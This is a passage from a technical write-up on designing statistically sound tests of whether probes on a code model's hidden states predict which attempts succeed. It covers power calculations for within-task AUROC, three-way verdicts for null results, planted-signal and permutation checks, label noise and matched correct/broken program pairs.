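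The false gains came from the rule for when to stop training. The software kept the version of each probe with the best validation accuracy, but the comparison used log loss, which measures how good the predicted probabilities are. The baseline therefore stopped too early and did worse than it should have. Choosing versions by log loss removed all the false gains. The coding team can run the same check by simulating outcomes from the text reader's probabilities and confirming that the hidden states don't improve predictions of those simulated outcomes.

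### How many tasks the test needs

The primary measure is within-task AUROC, which differences in difficulty between tasks can't raise. The team also fixes the weighting in advance, counting every success–failure pair equally. After four tokens, Bulut's AUROC was 0.496 when he weighted problems by their number of failures and 0.515 when he counted every pair equally. Both are compatible with chance, but a team that chose the weighting after seeing the results could pick the higher one.

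If a task has P failures and N successes, and the scores are unrelated to the outcomes, the number of correctly ordered pairs has a variance of PN(P + N + 1)/12. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues add these variances over tasks and divide by the total number of pairs to get the standard deviation under chance:

σ = √[Σ PN(P + N + 1)/12] / Σ PN.

With five successes and five failures, each task has 25 pairs and a variance of 25 × 11/12 = 22.9. For m such tasks,

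σ = √(22.9m) / (25m) = 0.19/√m.

A two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is 2.80σ above 0.5. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for significance, and 0.84, for power. Detecting 0.53 therefore requires σ = 0.03/2.80 = 0.0107, which takes about 320 tasks, or 3,200 attempts. Lopsided tasks raise the number:

| Results in ten attempts | Tasks to detect 0.53 | Tasks to detect 0.55 | Tasks to detect 0.60 |
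|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 320 | 115 | 29 |
| 3 and 7 | 381 | 137 | 35 |
| 2 and 8 | 500 | 180 | 45 |
| 1 and 9 | 888 | 320 | 80 |

With ten attempts at every task, the formula simplifies to σ² = 11/(12 × total pairs), so detecting 0.53 takes about 8,000 pairs, regardless of how they are distributed across tasks. If every task had five successes and five failures, it would contribute 25 pairs, and 320 tasks would be enough. But the split varies by chance even when the true success rate is exactly one half, so such tasks average 22.5 pairs and the test needs 355 of them.

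Real benchmarks are less favourable. With 142 mixed tasks, the Laguna test could detect a score as low as 0.554, which is 0.054 above 0.5. Detecting a difference of 0.03 would take (0.054/0.03)² = 3.24 times as many mixed tasks, or about 460. Only 41% of the original 500 tasks had mixed results for Laguna, so without screening the team would need more than 1,100 tasks in total.

These numbers are minimums, because the formula treats the scores as fixed. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, use the corresponding formula for a single held-out sample, but calibrate it by experiment when the scores come from cross-validation. If cross-validation widened the chance distribution by 40%, the required number of tasks would almost double.

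### What a null result has to rule out

A result that doesn't differ significantly from 0.5 may only mean that the test was too small. Hai and Li, who study probes for social bias, recommend calling such a result "underpowered" rather than concluding that the model is unbiased. To support a claim that there is no effect, the team needs an upper limit on the effect's size that is below the smallest effect it cares about.

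With 320 balanced tasks, the 95% interval extends about 0.021 on either side of the estimate. An estimate of 0.505 would rule out 0.53, because the interval's upper limit would be 0.526. An estimate of 0.515 would have an interval from 0.494 to 0.536, which rules out neither chance nor 0.53. With only 20 tasks, even an estimate of 0.5 would leave 0.58 possible.

The analysis plan should therefore allow three verdicts: a signal if the lower limit is above 0.5, no signal as large as 0.53 if the upper limit is below 0.53, and unresolved otherwise. The main rule in Kirin's plan for his second set of logic questions had only two labels, so it classified his unresolved result as "mostly difficulty".

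The team writes the plan before it sees any outcomes, so that it can't choose whichever analysis gives the best result. The plan has to specify even the random seed for dividing the tasks. When Kirin repeated his analysis with 31 different ways of breaking ties in the split, the interval for the gain excluded zero in 16.

### Planting a signal and shuffling outcomes

The team can test its method by planting a signal of known strength. It picks a random direction in the hidden states, shifts the states from every successful attempt slightly along it, and reruns the whole analysis. If values along the direction follow a normal distribution within each task, a shift of s standard deviations gives an ideal AUROC of Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A shift of 0.11 standard deviations gives 0.53, and 0.36 gives 0.60.

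Those are the scores of a probe that already knows the direction. The team's probe has to learn it from about 2,560 training attempts. If the team compresses the states to d = 100 uncorrelated components of equal spread, a standard approximation for the separation after training on n attempts is

s²/√(s² + 4d/n).

The planted AUROC of 0.53 would then come out as about 0.51, and the planted 0.60 as about 0.57. So 320 tasks are enough to test a probe with a true AUROC of 0.53 but may be far too few to train one. A null result would put an upper limit on how well this probe works, but a probe trained on more data might still find a signal in the same states.

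Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues planted a feature that revealed the outcome, but this could not show how weak a signal their method would detect. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), a study of neural-network checkpoints, instead reran its pipeline with planted signals of increasing strength. The pipeline detected them reliably only when they were about 7.7 times as strong as the signal in the real data, and the paper makes no claim about weaker signals. Liang and colleagues found that the correction that removed their false gains also made their test very insensitive. In two settings of 20 trials each, the corrected test never detected a weak planted signal, while a permutation test detected the same signal in 11 trials in one setting and 10 in the other.

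Planting can also check measurements unrelated to prediction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports an absence based on a curvature measurement. To test that measurement, the researchers first planted directions built to give readings of 4 and 2, and measured 4.00 and 2.00.

For the opposite check, the team shuffles the outcomes within each task 999 times, repeating the training and the choice of layer each time. If r of the shuffled runs match or beat the real result, the p-value is (r + 1)/1,000. A leak in the choice of layer would also raise the shuffled scores, so the team would notice it. Miglani and colleagues kept their fitted scores fixed while shuffling, and acknowledge that a proper test requires refitting. *Excess Separability*, like the test described here, refits the probe for every shuffle.

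*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends randomising the network instead, which the team can do by repeating the test on an untrained copy of the model. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which uncorrected statistics appeared to show brain activity in a dead salmon.

### Dependent attempts, many tests and wrong labels

Treating ten attempts at one task as independent evidence makes confidence intervals too narrow. The team therefore resamples whole tasks, with all their attempts, and refits the probe each time. *Excess Separability* warns that resampling with a fixed probe understates the uncertainty. In Miglani and colleagues' analysis, the software merged the copies when it drew the same problem twice, which also made the intervals unreliable, so they compare only point estimates.

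The main result comes from a single test, but the team may also want to examine other layers and positions. Four layers and four positions would require 16 tests, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 56%. The Holm correction reduces this risk by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/16, the next with 0.05/15 and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues had one result with p = 0.027 that was not significant after this correction.

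Test suites also make mistakes. Suppose a share a of the attempts marked as successes actually failed, and a share b of those marked as failures actually succeeded. If these errors are unrelated to the probe's score, the measured AUROC is

0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5)(1 − a − b).

With a and b both at 5%, a true 0.53 would appear as 0.527, and detecting it would take about 395 balanced tasks instead of 320. Random errors like these can hide a signal but not create one. A test suite that rejects correct programs because their output format is unusual is a more serious problem, because the probe could score well by predicting the format. The team should check a sample of labels by hand, including failures with high probe scores and successes with low ones. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured sensitivity to random errors by corrupting known fractions of the labels and retraining their predictor.

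### Pairs of programs that differ only in the fault

Even within a task, successful and failed attempts can differ in style, length and choice of algorithm. To test whether a probe detects the fault itself rather than these differences, researchers can pair a working program with a copy broken by one small change. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) did this for two benchmarks, HumanEval and the harder BigCodeBench, in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*. They applied 20 kinds of edit, such as changing "+" to "−" or deleting a statement, and kept only the edited programs that failed their tests.

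Using matched pairs of correct and broken programs, the researchers computed the difference between the average hidden states for each kind of program in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. This difference defines a direction, which they tested on new matched pairs and on choosing a correct program from four candidates for the same task, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. For comparison, they computed a second direction from pairs in which the incorrect program was a model's own failed attempt.

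| Test | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| New matched pairs (guessing: 50%) | 83.3% | 71.6% |
| Choosing among four candidates, direction from matched pairs | 19.6% | 47.6% |
| Choosing among four candidates, direction from models' failed attempts | 56.7% | 52.8% |

On BigCodeBench, the direction that separated matched pairs well did worse than guessing when used to choose between independent programs. Part of the problem was the choice of layer. When Ribeiro and colleagues chose the layer using the candidate programs instead of the matched pairs, the result rose to 32.9%, still far below 56.7%. They also had another model rewrite the broken programs in a different style but keep the fault. Adding these versions made almost no difference.

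They conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy is a different skill from judging an independent attempt. An edited program may contain something out of place, whereas a model's own wrong solution can be consistent throughout. Miglani and colleagues' probe succeeded on similar small edits, including an AUROC of 0.692 on HumanEval+. They took this as evidence that it detects correctness rather than style, but the BigCodeBench result shows that such a probe may still fail on ordinary attempts.

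For the 64-token study, a matched pair could be two openings with the same plan, except that one stops a loop a step too early. A lower score for the faulty opening would show that the probe reacts to a mistake already in the text, but not that it can forecast one. The main test must therefore use the model's own attempts, with matched pairs as a supplement.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

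Only some conclusions require the full design. The table lists the minimum evidence needed for each claim such a study might make.

| Claim | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The hidden state correlates with the outcome | A higher score than the same probe refitted to shuffled outcomes |
| It forecasts which tasks the model will solve | Unseen tasks, a state from before the answer, and a higher pooled AUROC than a good difficulty baseline |
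| It adds to what the text reveals | A gain over a strong text reader on the same tokens, and no gain when simulated outcomes depend only on that reader |
| It forecasts which attempts at a task will succeed | Repeated attempts, a fixed early token, and a within-task AUROC whose lower limit is above 0.5 |
| It contains no useful attempt-level signal that this kind of probe can find | An upper limit below the smallest useful AUROC, and recovery of a planted signal of that size |
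| The probe detects faults rather than style | Success on matched pairs and on independently written attempts |
| The signal is specific to this model | A worse forecast from another model's hidden states on the same tasks |
| The direction affects the outcome | Steering that changes success more than random directions do, without general damage |
| The forecast improves decisions | Better results than the best policy without the probe, at the same total cost |
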